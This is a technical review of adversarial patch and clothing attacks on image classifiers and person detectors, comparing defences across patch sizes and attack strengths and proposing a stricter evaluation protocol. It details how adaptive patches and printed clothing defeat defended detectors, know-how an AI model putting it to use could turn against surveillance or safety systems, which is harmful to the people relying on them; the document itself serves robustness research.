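*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* provides the cleanest evidence of failure in a detector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues enlarged a patch while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. They tested Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then labels each one, with a defence called feature norm clipping. The detector converts each region of the image into a list of numbers, and adversarial patches tend to produce lists with unusually large values. The defence caps the overall magnitude of these lists. It has no setting for patch size, so there is no obvious reason for it to stop working at a particular size.

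Zhang and colleagues used the attack of Thys and colleagues on photographs of people. They started with a patch whose edge was 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box and increased the edge by up to half. The patch was always 300 by 300 pixels before the program scaled it to fit the person, so enlarging it did not give the attacker more pixel values to choose.

At the starting size, the defended detector kept an AP above 53 against every type of patch tested, while the undefended detector scored 37.30. The defended detector's AP stayed above 60 against larger patches that the attacker had optimised on the undefended model, but under an adaptive attack it fell quickly as the patch grew. When the patch's edge was 1.5 times its starting length (2.25 times the area), the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

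This defence lost its advantage only when the patch was larger than usual and the attack was adaptive. It kept the advantage against larger non-adaptive patches and against adaptive patches of the usual size, so testing only non-adaptive patches or only the usual size would have missed the failure.

The result has limited bearing on patch adversarial training because this detector was never trained on patches. Clipping puts a fixed limit on what any one region can contribute, and the model does not learn this rule from examples. Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that enlarging the patch could make "these defense methods" fail, but they report a test of size alone only for feature norm clipping. They tested the other defences directly on clothing.

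### Adversarial clothing

Adversarial clothing has a harmful pattern across the shirt and trousers, so the pattern covers most of the person. Zhang and colleagues chose it because patterned clothes would not look odd, as carrying a huge board would. They tested nine defences, first on computer-generated images of a clothed person against real backgrounds and then with real clothes.

One detector had pixel-noise training, in which no pixel changed by more than 4/255. In the generated images, its AP was 93.72 when the clothes had a random texture and 5.97 when the texture came from an adaptive attack. Both textures cover the same area, so covering the person does not by itself defeat the detector. Switching from the random texture to the adaptive attack lowered AP from 89.05 to 0.91 for the detector with feature clipping and from 88.52 to 0.03 for the undefended one. Pixel-noise training gave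 similar results on FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes in a single pass, with an AP of 91.56 for the random texture and 5.24 under adaptive attack.

The researchers then filmed two people turning in a circle while wearing the printed clothes. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector produced no person box with confidence above 0.5 that matched the person's true position. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded for four sets of clothes, each meant to fool different detectors.

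| Detector | Clothes for the undefended detector | Clothes for the noise-trained detector | Clothes for the clipping detector | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Pixel-noise training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| Feature clipping | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |

The last set defeated each of the nine defences at least 64.84% of the time, and pixel-noise training was the most effective defence. From directly in front, the attack success rate was above 80% against every defence. For most defences it was lower when the person stood side-on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the camera then sees less of the pattern, which would fit the idea that area matters. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/128, so each is probably based on 128 video frames. Because the films show only two people, the small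 differences between defences mean little, but the gap between 5.47% and 76.56% is far too large to be chance.

That gap also complicates the argument that area defeats defences. The noise-trained detector still detected a person covered from shoulder to ankle in an adversarial pattern in about 95% of frames when the pattern targeted a different model. The pattern covered the same area in both cases, and the difference was whether the attacker had optimised it against this detector. The results for feature clipping point the other way. It withstood enlarged patches made to attack the undefended detector, but clothes made to attack that same detector beat it 95.31% of the time. Some property of the clothing, whether its greater area, its shape or the way it wraps around the body, defeated feature clipping when a patch with 2.25 times the usual area had not.

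The tests can't separate these possibilities. Clothing changes the shape of the attacked region as well as its area, and it bends and turns with the wearer. The detector Zhang and colleagues tested was also trained against pixel noise rather than patches, and they don't report how it performs against an ordinary small patch, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline. Li and colleagues did find that a detector trained with small patches alone was poorly robust to clothing textures. This supports the case for failure, but the shape of the attacked region changed in that test too.

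Of the nine defences, the closest to patch training is a "universal defensive frame", a border optimised together with the attacking patch and added to each image. The detector with this frame scored 73.25 with random clothing and 1.51 with adversarial clothing, even though the attacker had not targeted the frame. The training changed only the border, not the detector's weights, so the result is suggestive at best.

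### Size tests in a broader comparison

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences across 11 detectors and 13 kinds of patch attack, using 94,000 images in all. The defences located larger patches more accurately, but the detectors were worse at finding the people wearing them.

Most of these defences find the patch and blank it out, often with black pixels. Blanking out a large patch also hides a large part of the person, which may explain the result. Testing with plain black squares of the same sizes would show how much of the drop in performance comes from hiding the person. A detector trained to withstand patches doesn't blank anything out, so it may not lose performance this way.

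Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of patches. On YOLOv3, a later version of the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, going from one patch to three lowered the AP of the nine defences without formal guarantees by 1 to 7 points. This decline was mild, even though the covered area would have tripled if each patch kept its size. However, Zheng and colleagues made these patches without taking the defences into account, and their separate adaptive attacks did far more harm to several of the defences.

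Their results also show how easily a failure against an unfamiliar patch can be mistaken for a failure against a large one. A defence called SAC, which uses a second network to mark the patch's pixels before removing them, left the detector with an AP of only 4.17 against a rectangular patch called AdvCloak. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wide range of patches that did not include AdvCloak, the AP rose to 71.29. AdvCloak covered the same area in both tests, so the original failure came from what SAC had learned, not from how much of the person the patch hid. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, AdvCloak also gave the other eight defences their lowest scores in a comparison of five patch shapes, but the attack method changed along with the shape.

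### An adversarially trained detector at three sizes

None of these tests varies only the patch size on a detector trained to withstand patches. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced SAC, comes closest, with an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN as a baseline. The training attack took 30 steps of 0.067 each on a scale from 0 to 1. Steps of that size are far too large for faint noise, so the attack almost certainly used patches, but Liu and colleagues don't give the patch size.

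The detector was tested with square patches, optimised for each image over 200 steps and placed at random. The scores are average precision (AP), averaged over all object categories in COCO, a standard collection of images of everyday scenes.

| Detector | No patch | 75 by 75 | 100 by 100 | 125 by 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.0 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 40.2 | 23.5 | 18.6 | 13.9 |

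Although the largest patch has 2.8 times the area of the smallest, the trained detector's lead hardly changes, at 3.7, 4.2 and 4.0 points. Its score falls gradually, by about 5 points with each increase in patch size. On xView, a collection of overhead images, the lead shrinks from 3.7 points with 50 by 50 patches to 1.5 with 75 by 75 and 1.9 with 100 by 100. The larger patches seem to remove part of the benefit on xView, though the scores vary by up to 1.6 points between rounds of the test.

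This is weak evidence against a sudden collapse, because the trained detector had little protection to lose. Training gained it only 4 points under attack and lost it 9 on clean COCO images. Liu and colleagues made only ten passes through the training data, because each pass over COCO took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors, and they say longer training might have produced a better model. A detector that resisted 75 by 75 patches well could still lose most of that resistance at 125 by 125.

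## How the answer depends on the strength of the attack

Two studies can test the same model at the same patch size and report very different accuracy, because one attacker searched harder than the other. Measured accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Let A(s) be the true robust accuracy of a fixed model against patches of size s, and let g(s) be the share of images for which a harmful patch exists but the search missed it. The measured accuracy is

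M(s) = A(s) + g(s)

and the measured drop from a small size s to a larger size t is

M(s) − M(t) = [A(s) − A(t)] + [g(s) − g(t)]

The decline looks too gentle or too late when the last bracket is negative, and too steep when it is positive. Nobody can measure g directly, but testing the same model with a stronger attack at the same patch size gives a lower bound on g. Rao and colleagues ran such tests on CIFAR-10 with the patch fixed at 8 by 8 pixels.

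### A patch that moves as it changes

The attack updates the pixels as in the training procedure described earlier. After each update, the program tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps whichever position gives the highest loss, including the current one. A faster version tries only one random direction per step. The full search needs about five times as many forward passes through the network as an attack that doesn't move the patch, and the faster version needs about twice as many.

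The search is local, so the patch reaches a harmful position only if the moves on the way there also raise the loss. The attack therefore runs several times from new random starts. An image counts as an error if any run succeeds or if the model gets it wrong without a patch.

Rao and colleagues trained one model with patches at a fixed position, one with patches at random positions, one with the one-direction search and one with the full search. All four training attacks took 25 steps per image.

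### More steps at the same size

The table shows robust error in percent when the attacker places patches at random and doesn't move them. The first five columns of figures use three starts per image.

| Model | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained on random-noise patches | 54.7 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
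| Patch-trained, fixed position | 31.2 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Patch-trained, random positions | 16.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

With no change in patch size, greater search effort raises the error of the model trained on random positions by 41 points, from 16.4% to 57.2%. By comparison, the full-precision model of Guesmi and colleagues lost 17 points when the patch grew from 8 by 8 to 10 by 10, and the best sign model of Wu and colleagues lost 32 points as the patch grew to five times its training area. Differences in search effort can therefore be as large as the effects researchers have attributed to patch size.

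In the bottom row, the error rises by less than 2 points between 10 and 100 steps, so an evaluator who stopped there would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the search had converged. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the error rises by another 39 points. One possible reason is that training used 25-step attacks, so the model learned to resist the patches that short searches find. Even 1,000 steps may be too few, since the error rose by 19 points between 500 and 1,000.

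An undefended model is a poor guide to how many steps are enough, because 10 steps already fool it on nearly every image.

Restarts can't always replace long runs. Against the model trained on random positions, thirty starts of 100 steps give an error of 33.0%, while three starts of 1,000 steps give 57.2%, although both use 3,000 steps per image. Against the model trained on random noise, the many short runs do slightly better. Combining both sets of runs raises the error on the random-position model to 60.9%, so the short runs caused errors on some images where the long ones failed.

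### What a limited attack hides

The next table uses the attack with full position search. The limited version has 50 steps and three starts, and the strongest version combines the 33 runs just described.

| Patch-trained model | Limited attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| One-direction search | 26.0 | 62.8 |
| Full search | 24.4 | 45.1 |

The three models look equally robust under the limited attack, with errors less than 2 points apart, but their errors are 18 points apart under the strongest attack. A weak attack can similarly hide a difference between two patch sizes, and the resulting curve would look flat.

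For the model trained with full search, the patch's position matters less than the number of attack steps. Its error under the strongest attack is 39.6% with random positions and 45.1% when the attack searches for a position. Position can matter most for a model trained with patches in only one place. On German traffic signs, the fixed-position model's error is 3.0% when the patch stays at one fixed position and 93.9% when the attacker can move it.

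The strength of the attack used in training also matters. When Rao and colleagues trained a random-position model with 50 steps instead of 25, its error under the strongest attack fell from 63.3% to 35.7%. This model did better than the one trained with full position search, although its training attack needed fewer forward passes. Position search helped more on traffic signs, where the 50-step random-position model had about twice the error of the model trained with the one-direction search. Two studies that both train on 8 by 8 patches may therefore produce models with very different levels of protection.

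### Universal and image-specific patches

An attacker who can tailor the patch to each image can also use the same patch on every image, so the true error under image-specific attack is at least as high as under universal attack when the patch size and permitted positions are the same. In Rao and colleagues' tests with 8 by 8 patches, the full-search model had an error of 8.8% on clean images, 9.1% under a universal patch aimed at a single class, and 45.1% under the strongest image-specific attack. Testing only the universal patch would have suggested that patches of this size do the model almost no harm.

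That was probably not a strong universal attack. The undefended model still classified about a quarter of the images correctly, and the attack targeted only one class and couldn't cover the centre of the picture. Guesmi and colleagues followed the same training method and also optimised a patch over many images, and their 8 by 8 patch succeeded 40.39% of the time. But they trained their models for 50 passes through the data rather than 200, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

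A thorough search can make universal patches very effective against patch-trained models. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) tested patches of 24 by 24 pixels on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, so each patch covered 14% of the image. They ran each attack for 2,500 steps, with a fresh batch of images at every step, and repeated it with seven step sizes and three momentum settings. Some runs started from random noise and others from a shrunken photograph, and some passed the patch through a filter that removes fine detail. They also tried patches that had worked against the same model earlier in its training.

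A model trained on image-specific patches got 57% of clean images right but 6% under the worst of these attacks. For some of the trained models, only a few attack settings lowered accuracy much, so an evaluator who picked one setting could easily have reported that the model was robust. Another model, trained alongside a single universal patch, had 41% accuracy against patches that started as noise and 9% against patches that started as photographs.

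Metzen and colleagues propose a training method that stores 1,000 patches and improves them as the model learns. The resulting model kept 53% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. When the stored patches started as random noise instead of photographs, accuracy was 56% against attacks that also started from noise, but 26% against attacks with the detail filter. The filter limits the attacker to smooth patches, which an unfiltered attack could also use. A perfect unfiltered search would therefore have reduced accuracy to 26% or lower, so the 56% figure greatly overstates the model's robustness.

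### The attacks behind the published size sweeps

Metzen and colleagues also tested their models at several patch sizes. Their method beat all the others at every size below 40 by 40 (2.8 times the training area). This is further evidence that patch training can help against patches larger than those used in training, although it shows how the method compares with others rather than how steeply its performance declines as patches grow. The table compares the attacks used in this and the other size tests on adversarially trained models.

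| Size test | Kind of patch | Search effort | New patch for each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, faces | Universal, aimed at one person | 27 photographs, 20 passes, 100 steps each; no restarts reported | Apparently |
| Wu and colleagues, signs | Universal, aimed at one sign | 15 images, 5 passes, 100 steps each; no restarts reported | Apparently |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Universal | Not reported | Apparently |
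| Metzen and colleagues | Universal | 2,500 steps and many settings in the main test | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues, detectors | Image-specific | 200 steps | Yes |

All four tests on classifiers used universal patches, so none of them shows how a patch-trained classifier performs against larger image-specific patches. The plateau on faces and the gentle slope on traffic signs are the results that most need retesting.

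The test of Liu and colleagues' detector probably overstates how well the defence works. Two hundred attack steps are plenty against an undefended model but may be too few against a trained one, if detectors behave like the CIFAR-10 classifiers. In that case, the trained detector's lead of about 4 points would be an overestimate at every patch size, and the true lead could have shrunk as the patch grew without this appearing in the results.

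The universal patches don't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Guesmi and colleagues also used a universal patch and found a substantial loss at only 1.56 times the area of the smaller patch.

### When measured accuracy rises with size

If each patch is optimized for a single image, and every position allowed for the smaller patch lies inside one allowed for the larger patch, then measured accuracy should not rise with patch size by more than sampling error. If it does, the search at the larger size must have missed patches that fool the model.

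The nesting argument also gives a way to correct the curve. For every image that a small patch fooled, the evaluator can place that patch inside the larger one, fill the rest with the original pixels and count the image as an error at the larger size. The corrected curve can't rise as the patch grows, but it may still be inaccurate, since an attack that is too weak at every size also gives a falling curve.

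Optimising a new patch for each size is necessary, but the search can fail to find a strong one. *Area is all you need* optimised one patch at a large size and another at a small size, then tested each at both sizes. At the small size, the shrunken large patch succeeded 22% of the time and the patch optimised for that size only 2%, so the search at the small size had missed a much stronger patch. The paper suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find for very small patches. A comparison across sizes that used only the patches optimised for each size would have greatly exaggerated the effect of size.

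### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved attacks on adversarially trained models mainly by placing patches better and optimising them against the defended model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) uses a map from an image segmentation model to choose where to put an existing patch. This raised the success rate against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.31–0.36 to 0.39. The method doesn't optimise the patch, so 0.39 is far from a worst case. The benchmark's comparison of patch sizes uses a ResNet-18 without adversarial training.

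Among detector studies, *IPG* (2025) trains on generated patches and then runs the attack again on the trained model, which is a better test than reusing patches made for the old one. Li and colleagues also attack their trained detector directly. Patches made for other models had almost no effect on it, but a 200-step attack on each bounding box reduced its AP for people in COCO to 34.5. Its AP was 77.6 under the universal patch of Thys and colleagues, measured on a different set of photographs. Some of that gap comes from the photographs, so it doesn't show exactly how much image-specific patches add.

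*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines a detector defence with adversarial training and reports results for adaptive and non-adaptive attacks separately. The defended detector scores at least 89.62 against patches that have to look natural. Because this requirement limits the attacker, an unrestricted patch of the same size might lower the score considerably. Zheng and colleagues found that defences with complex or random components held up better than other defences under adaptive attack. This could be because they are more robust, or because effective attacks on them are harder to find.

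### A test that would tell a plateau from a weak attack

Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier has trained on 8 by 8 patches and seems to keep its accuracy up to 12 by 12. The following test would show whether to believe it:

1. Use the same 1,000 images at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 pixels per side, which gives size ratios from 1 to 4. Let the patches go anywhere in both training and testing, because a 12 by 12 patch doesn't fit in the 11-pixel border of Rao and colleagues. They kept patches off the centre because covering the object lowered accuracy by itself, so the test also needs plain grey patches as a control.
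2. Optimise a separate patch for each image at each size, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and at least three starts. Start some runs from noise, some from pieces of other photographs and some from patches that worked at a neighbouring size.
3. Keep increasing the number of steps until accuracy stays level over two tenfold increases, beginning above the number of steps used in training. One level stretch isn't enough, as the results between 10 and 100 steps show.
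4. On a smaller set of images, try every position. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) does this with up to 150 steps at each position. An 8 by 8 patch has 625 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so the search takes up to 93,750 steps per image.
5. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients, and count an image as an error if any attack succeeds.

The random-search attack that Cosgrove and colleagues used would suit the last step. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that it did worse than the gradient attack of Rao and colleagues on undefended ImageNet classifiers. It fooled VGG on 87.8% of images, while the gradient attack fooled it on 98.3%. But a version of the random search beat the gradient attacks on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models when the attacker could change any 24 pixels. It produced robust errors of 85.7% and 81.0%, compared with 68.7% and 72.7% for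 the best gradient attack. Those pixels didn't form a patch, but the result shows why a gradient attack alone may not be enough to test an adversarially trained model.

The test is practical, since it takes only slightly more computation than training one of the 25-step models. Attacking 1,000 images at five patch sizes, with three starts of 10,000 steps each, requires 150 million gradient computations. Training one of those models took about 135 million, counting 200 passes through 50,000 images with half of each batch under attack.

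The invented accuracies below show how to read the result.

| Model and search | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 | 12 by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 1,000 steps | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Model A, 10,000 steps | 58 | 56 | 54 |
| Model B, 1,000 steps | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Model B, 10,000 steps | 58 | 41 | 22 |

With a 1,000-step attack, the curves for both models have the same gentle slope as patch size increases. Running the attack for more steps barely changes Model A's results at any size, as expected if its plateau is real. For Model B, the gap between the 1,000-step curve and the curve for the longer attack widens as the patch grows, so its apparent plateau came from an attack that was too weak at the larger sizes. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about 3 points either way, far less than the gap at 12 by 12.

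The accuracy at which Model A levels off would still be an upper bound on its robust accuracy, since a better attack might appear later. Only a certificate for that model could rule this out.

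## Why a larger patch does more damage

A longer search measures more precisely how accuracy changes with patch size, but it doesn't explain why larger patches do more damage. Some of the loss comes from covering the object rather than from the adversarial pattern, since a blank card over half of a road sign also makes the sign harder to recognise. If covering caused most of the loss, a patch-trained model that fails against large patches might still be resisting their patterns well.

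A larger patch hides more of the object, gives the attacker more pixels to set, and affects more of the network's internal features, which are the numbers the network computes from different regions of the image and combines into an answer. Researchers can isolate each effect by comparing patches or models that differ only in that respect.

### A blank patch in the same place

A grey, white or random-noise patch with the same size and position as the adversarial one controls for the effect of covering part of the object. If the attack searches for the most harmful position, the control has to use that position too. Otherwise, harm from hiding a vital part of the object would be attributed to the pattern.

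An attacker who can tailor the patch to each image could also choose a grey one. A model's accuracy with grey patches is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy against patches of the same size in the same positions.

Covering part of an object, even with a plain shape, can do little harm up to a point and then a great deal. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests a model that estimates which way an object is facing, with a black rectangle over part of the object's bounding box. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the rectangle grew to about 40% of the box, then dropped sharply beyond 50%. The task isn't classification, so the 50% mark may not carry over to classifiers. But because a sudden drop can occur without an adversarial pattern, the shape of an accuracy curve doesn't show whether the pattern or the covering caused the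 damage.

At smaller sizes, a patch's pattern usually matters far more than the part of the image it hides. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) attacks a system that retrieves photographs of the same person. The system's retrieval score was 90% with no patch, 75% with a random patch and 0.4% with an adversarial one. Making the adversarial patch three times smaller raised the score to as much as 60%. The full-size random patch lowered the score by only 15 points, so hiding less of the image can't explain most of a 60-point recovery.

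The choice of control also matters, because a plain grey one measures lost information, while a noisy or textured one also includes some distraction. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered up to 90% of photographs of 196 kinds of car with either plain grey or cut-outs of vegetation, rubble and smoke. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy much more than grey did over the same area, and they drew the network's attention away from the car, although nobody had optimised them to do so. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses both a black screen and random noise as baselines, so a reader can separate the effect of lost information from that of distraction.

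### White patches on an undefended detector

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, built a covering control into their measure of success. They attacked YOLOv3 with universal patches meant to make every object in the picture disappear, including objects that the patch didn't touch. For each image, success is

max(0, 1 − objects found with the adversarial patch / objects found with a white patch)

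with both patches at the same size and place. An object that the white patch also hides doesn't count as a success. Replacing white with other colours made no significant difference.

In one experiment, patches ranged from 20 to 140 pixels wide on images 416 pixels wide. The attack's success rate stayed under 50% for patches narrower than 60 pixels (2.1% of the image). It exceeded 90% at 100 pixels (5.8%), and larger patches raised it little further. Since this measure already excludes the effect of covering part of the image, nearly all of the rise must come from the patch's extra pixels and wider reach.

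They also found that a patch optimised for one fixed position succeeded 95% of the time there, but only about 18% of the time after a shift of as little as one pixel. The shifted patch hides almost exactly the same part of the picture, so hiding that part can't have caused the original success.

The size test used only eight images, so its exact percentages are unreliable. The rise from under 50% to over 90% is large, but the curve could easily bend at a different point with other images.

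Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) ran a similar test in *Breaking the Illusion*, using printed patches on objects in a room. YOLOv5's confidence in a tennis racket was 0.86 with a 7 cm patch and 0.09 with an 11 cm patch, which has 2.5 times the area. They accepted a result only if a random-noise patch of the same size left confidence at least 0.3 higher. They can't have applied this rule to every entry, because a 4 cm patch left confidence in a plant at 0.80 and no score can reach 1.10. Where confidence fell close to zero, the rule makes sense and suggests that the patch's pattern helped cause the drop.

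### The same pattern over a larger area

An experimenter can separate the effect of area from that of the number of free pixels by stretching one design over a larger region. The extreme case is a plain patch, in which every pixel has the same value, so the attacker chooses only one value whatever the patch's size. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) calls this uniform occlusion and distinguishes it from non-uniform occlusion, in which each covered pixel can change independently.

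Each of the two T-shirt designs in *Area is all you need* came in two print sizes, 35 by 25 cm and 25 by 19 cm. The larger print had about 1.8 times the area of the smaller one. The table shows how often YOLOv2 missed the wearer and its average confidence that a person was there.

| Shirt | Missed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard control | 0% | 0.83 |
| Design optimised small, printed small | 2% | 0.64 |
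| Design optimised small, printed large | 0% | 0.70 |
| Design optimised large, printed small | 22% | 0.50 |
| Design optimised large, printed large | 43% | 0.33 |

More area nearly doubled the success rate of the design optimised at the large size, without adding any adjustable pixels. But the design optimised at the small size did slightly worse when printed larger, which contradicts the paper's title. More area therefore helped only when the pattern worked at the larger size. The checkerboard never hid the wearer, so an unusual shirt front wasn't enough.

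A second experiment in the same paper repeated a small tile, about 8 cm wide, across a whole shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89% of frames, compared with 42% for a single large patch. A design with few pixels the attacker can set independently can therefore do a lot of damage if it is optimised to be repeated. Each shirt's result comes from about 200 frames of one person, so the gap between 43% and 89% is more informative than the gap between 0% and 2%.

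Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attack six detectors and five vision-language models, which take a written request and return a box. They keep the patch design at 160 by 160 pixels and scale it to fit each person. As a control, they count only the images on which the model still finds the person behind a grey patch. Attack success generally rose as the edge of the patch grew from 0.25 to 1.0 times the shorter side of the person's box, but not at every step, which can happen with universal patches.

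Even with a fixed design size, the number of useful pixels varies somewhat with the size of the patch in the photograph. When a program shrinks a 160 by 160 design to 40 by 40 pixels, neighbouring pixels blend and fine detail disappears. Enlarging the patch restores some of that detail. The same is true of the 300 by 300 design in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. A grid of 8 by 8 coloured cells would be a cleaner control, because the cells stay distinct at every size tested.

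### How far the patch's influence spreads

A patch can affect features that depend mostly on other parts of the image. In ResNet-50, each feature before the final averaging step depends on a region 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel image. Xiang and colleagues examined the label that each of these features would give by itself. A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of these labels that were wrong from 27.0% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.9% to 84.4% on ImageNet.

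The control is a network whose features each see only a small region. If each feature sees a square r pixels wide, neighbouring features are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the patch can touch a block of features whose width is at most

w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

BagNet-17, a modified ResNet-50 with a receptive field of 17 pixels and a stride of 8, produces a 26 by 26 grid of features from a 224-pixel image. A 32-pixel patch can affect 6 by 6 of them, or 5%. A 96-pixel patch can affect 14 by 14, or 29%, and a 192-pixel patch can affect all of them.

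Xiang and colleagues tested three such networks on CIFAR-10, enlarging the images to 192 by 192 pixels and the patches in proportion. The certified accuracies below come from their defence, which masks suspicious features. The shares of features follow from the formula.

| Region seen by each feature | Features an 8 by 8 patch can touch | Certified, 2 by 2 patch | Certified, 5 by 5 patch | Certified, 8 by 8 patch |
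|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 by 33 | about 25% | 61.0 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| 17 by 17 | about 13% | 63.8 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| 9 by 9 | about 9% | 62.4 | 51.7 | 37.5 |

Within each column, the patch hides the same area and has the same number of free pixels. Yet as the patch grows from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8, the network with the largest regions loses 40 points and the one with the smallest loses 25, most likely because the patch has a wider reach in the network with larger regions. But small regions also lower accuracy on clean images, which is about 75% for the 9 by 9 network and 88% or more for the 33 by 33 one.

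These are guarantees, and how quickly they decline as the patch grows depends partly on the method of proof. The guarantees in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) decline more gently than these.

Xiang and colleagues also blanked out blocks of features without adding anything harmful. On CIFAR-10, removing an 8 by 8 block of features from BagNet-17, the most that an 8 by 8 patch can affect, lowered average accuracy only from 85.4% to 83.8%. But 29.0% of images were misclassified for at least one block position, compared with 14.6% when nothing was missing. Losing features therefore lowered accuracy by under 2 points on average but by about 14 points when the worst position was chosen for each image, so a control that blanks out features has to use the same position as the attack.

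### Splitting a fall in accuracy

With a grey control, the total loss at one patch size separates into two parts:

clean accuracy − accuracy under attack = (clean accuracy − accuracy with grey) + (accuracy with grey − accuracy under attack)

The first bracket is the covering part and the second is the adversarial part. Here is an invented example for a classifier trained on 8 by 8 patches. The figures are percentages of all test images, except in the last row.

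| | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 | 24 by 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no patch | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct with a grey patch | 87 | 72 | 30 |
| Correct under attack | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Covering part | 3 | 18 | 60 |
| Adversarial part | 27 | 42 | 27 |
| Attack success where grey fails to fool the model | 31% | 58% | 90% |

Robust accuracy falls by 30 points when the patch grows from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. Half of that drop (87 − 72 = 15 points) occurs because the larger patch covers more of the image. The other 15 points come from the patch's adversarial effect, which grows from 27 to 42 points. Only these 15 points are lost robustness, so reporting all 30 would double the true figure.

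Testing a stretched patch can further divide the 15 points lost to the adversarial pattern. Suppose the attacker optimises an 8 by 8 grid of colours, with each cell enlarged to 2 by 2 pixels, and the model then gets 38% right. Enlarging the patch without giving the attacker more values to choose has then lowered accuracy by 22 points, 15 from covering more of the image and 7 mainly from wider reach. The last 8 points, from 38% to 30%, come from letting the attacker set each pixel separately. This split is approximate, because a coarse grid can't reproduce the fine patterns of the small patch.

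At 24 by 24, the subtraction understates how harmful the pattern is. The adversarial part is back to 27 points, no higher than at 8 by 8, because the grey patch leaves few correct answers for the pattern to change. Liang and colleagues therefore use the measure in the last row, which counts only images that the model gets right with the grey patch. By that measure, the attack becomes steadily more effective as the patch grows.

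Liu and colleagues tested 100 by 100 patches on COCO. The patches lowered their undefended detector's score from 49.0 to 14.4, but the score was 45.0 when their defence found the patches and blacked them out. Covering part of the image therefore accounted for about 4 points of the drop, and the patches' pattern for about 31. They placed the patches at random, often away from the objects, so covering would lower the score more if the attacker aimed at the object.

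### When the evidence is gone

A large enough patch hides everything that identifies the object, and a wrong answer then no longer shows a weakness in the model. How large depends on the object. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) reports that 47.2% of the objects in COCO each take up less than 1% of the image, so a patch covering 1% of the image can hide them completely. In PASCAL VOC the share is only 9.7%. Schack and colleagues left out their results for a bottle and a plant with 16 cm patches because the noise patch hid too much of them.

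A patch of a given size leaves more of a large object visible. Xiang and colleagues show that a 96 by 96 pixel block, 18% of the picture, can cover the whole object in some ImageNet photographs, but they still certify 50.7% of images in a ten-class subset against patches of that size in any position. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that give several labels per image, still scores 70.0 on clean images when its masks are large enough for a patch covering 32% of the picture, compared with 85.7 at the smallest size. Its certified score at 32% is close to zero.

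A model may fail on an image with a grey patch even though enough evidence remains for another model to recognise it. Gijzen and colleagues greyed out the distracting texture and switched between models trained for different levels of covering, which raised average accuracy across those levels by 23.7 points over a model trained only on clean images. *PatchCleanser* provides a stricter test of whether enough evidence remains. If a classifier labels an image correctly under every pair of plain masks, and at least one mask in the set covers each possible patch, the defence provably gives the right label whatever the patch contains. An image that passes this test must have enough evidence in its visible part for the classifier to recognise it.

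One way to avoid the problem is to keep patches away from the centre of the image, as Rao and colleagues did, but that limits the sizes that fit. If the image is n pixels wide and the protected square c pixels wide, the largest square patch covers this share of the image:

((n − c) / 2n)²

In a 32 by 32 pixel image, the largest square patch that fits outside a 10 by 10 pixel centre is 11 by 11 pixels. It covers 11.8% of the image, 1.9 times the area of an 8 by 8 patch. However small the centre is, a square patch outside it covers less than 25% of the image, the size at which the face models of Wu and colleagues had collapsed. Longer strips would fit around the edge, but they would change the patch's shape as well as its size.

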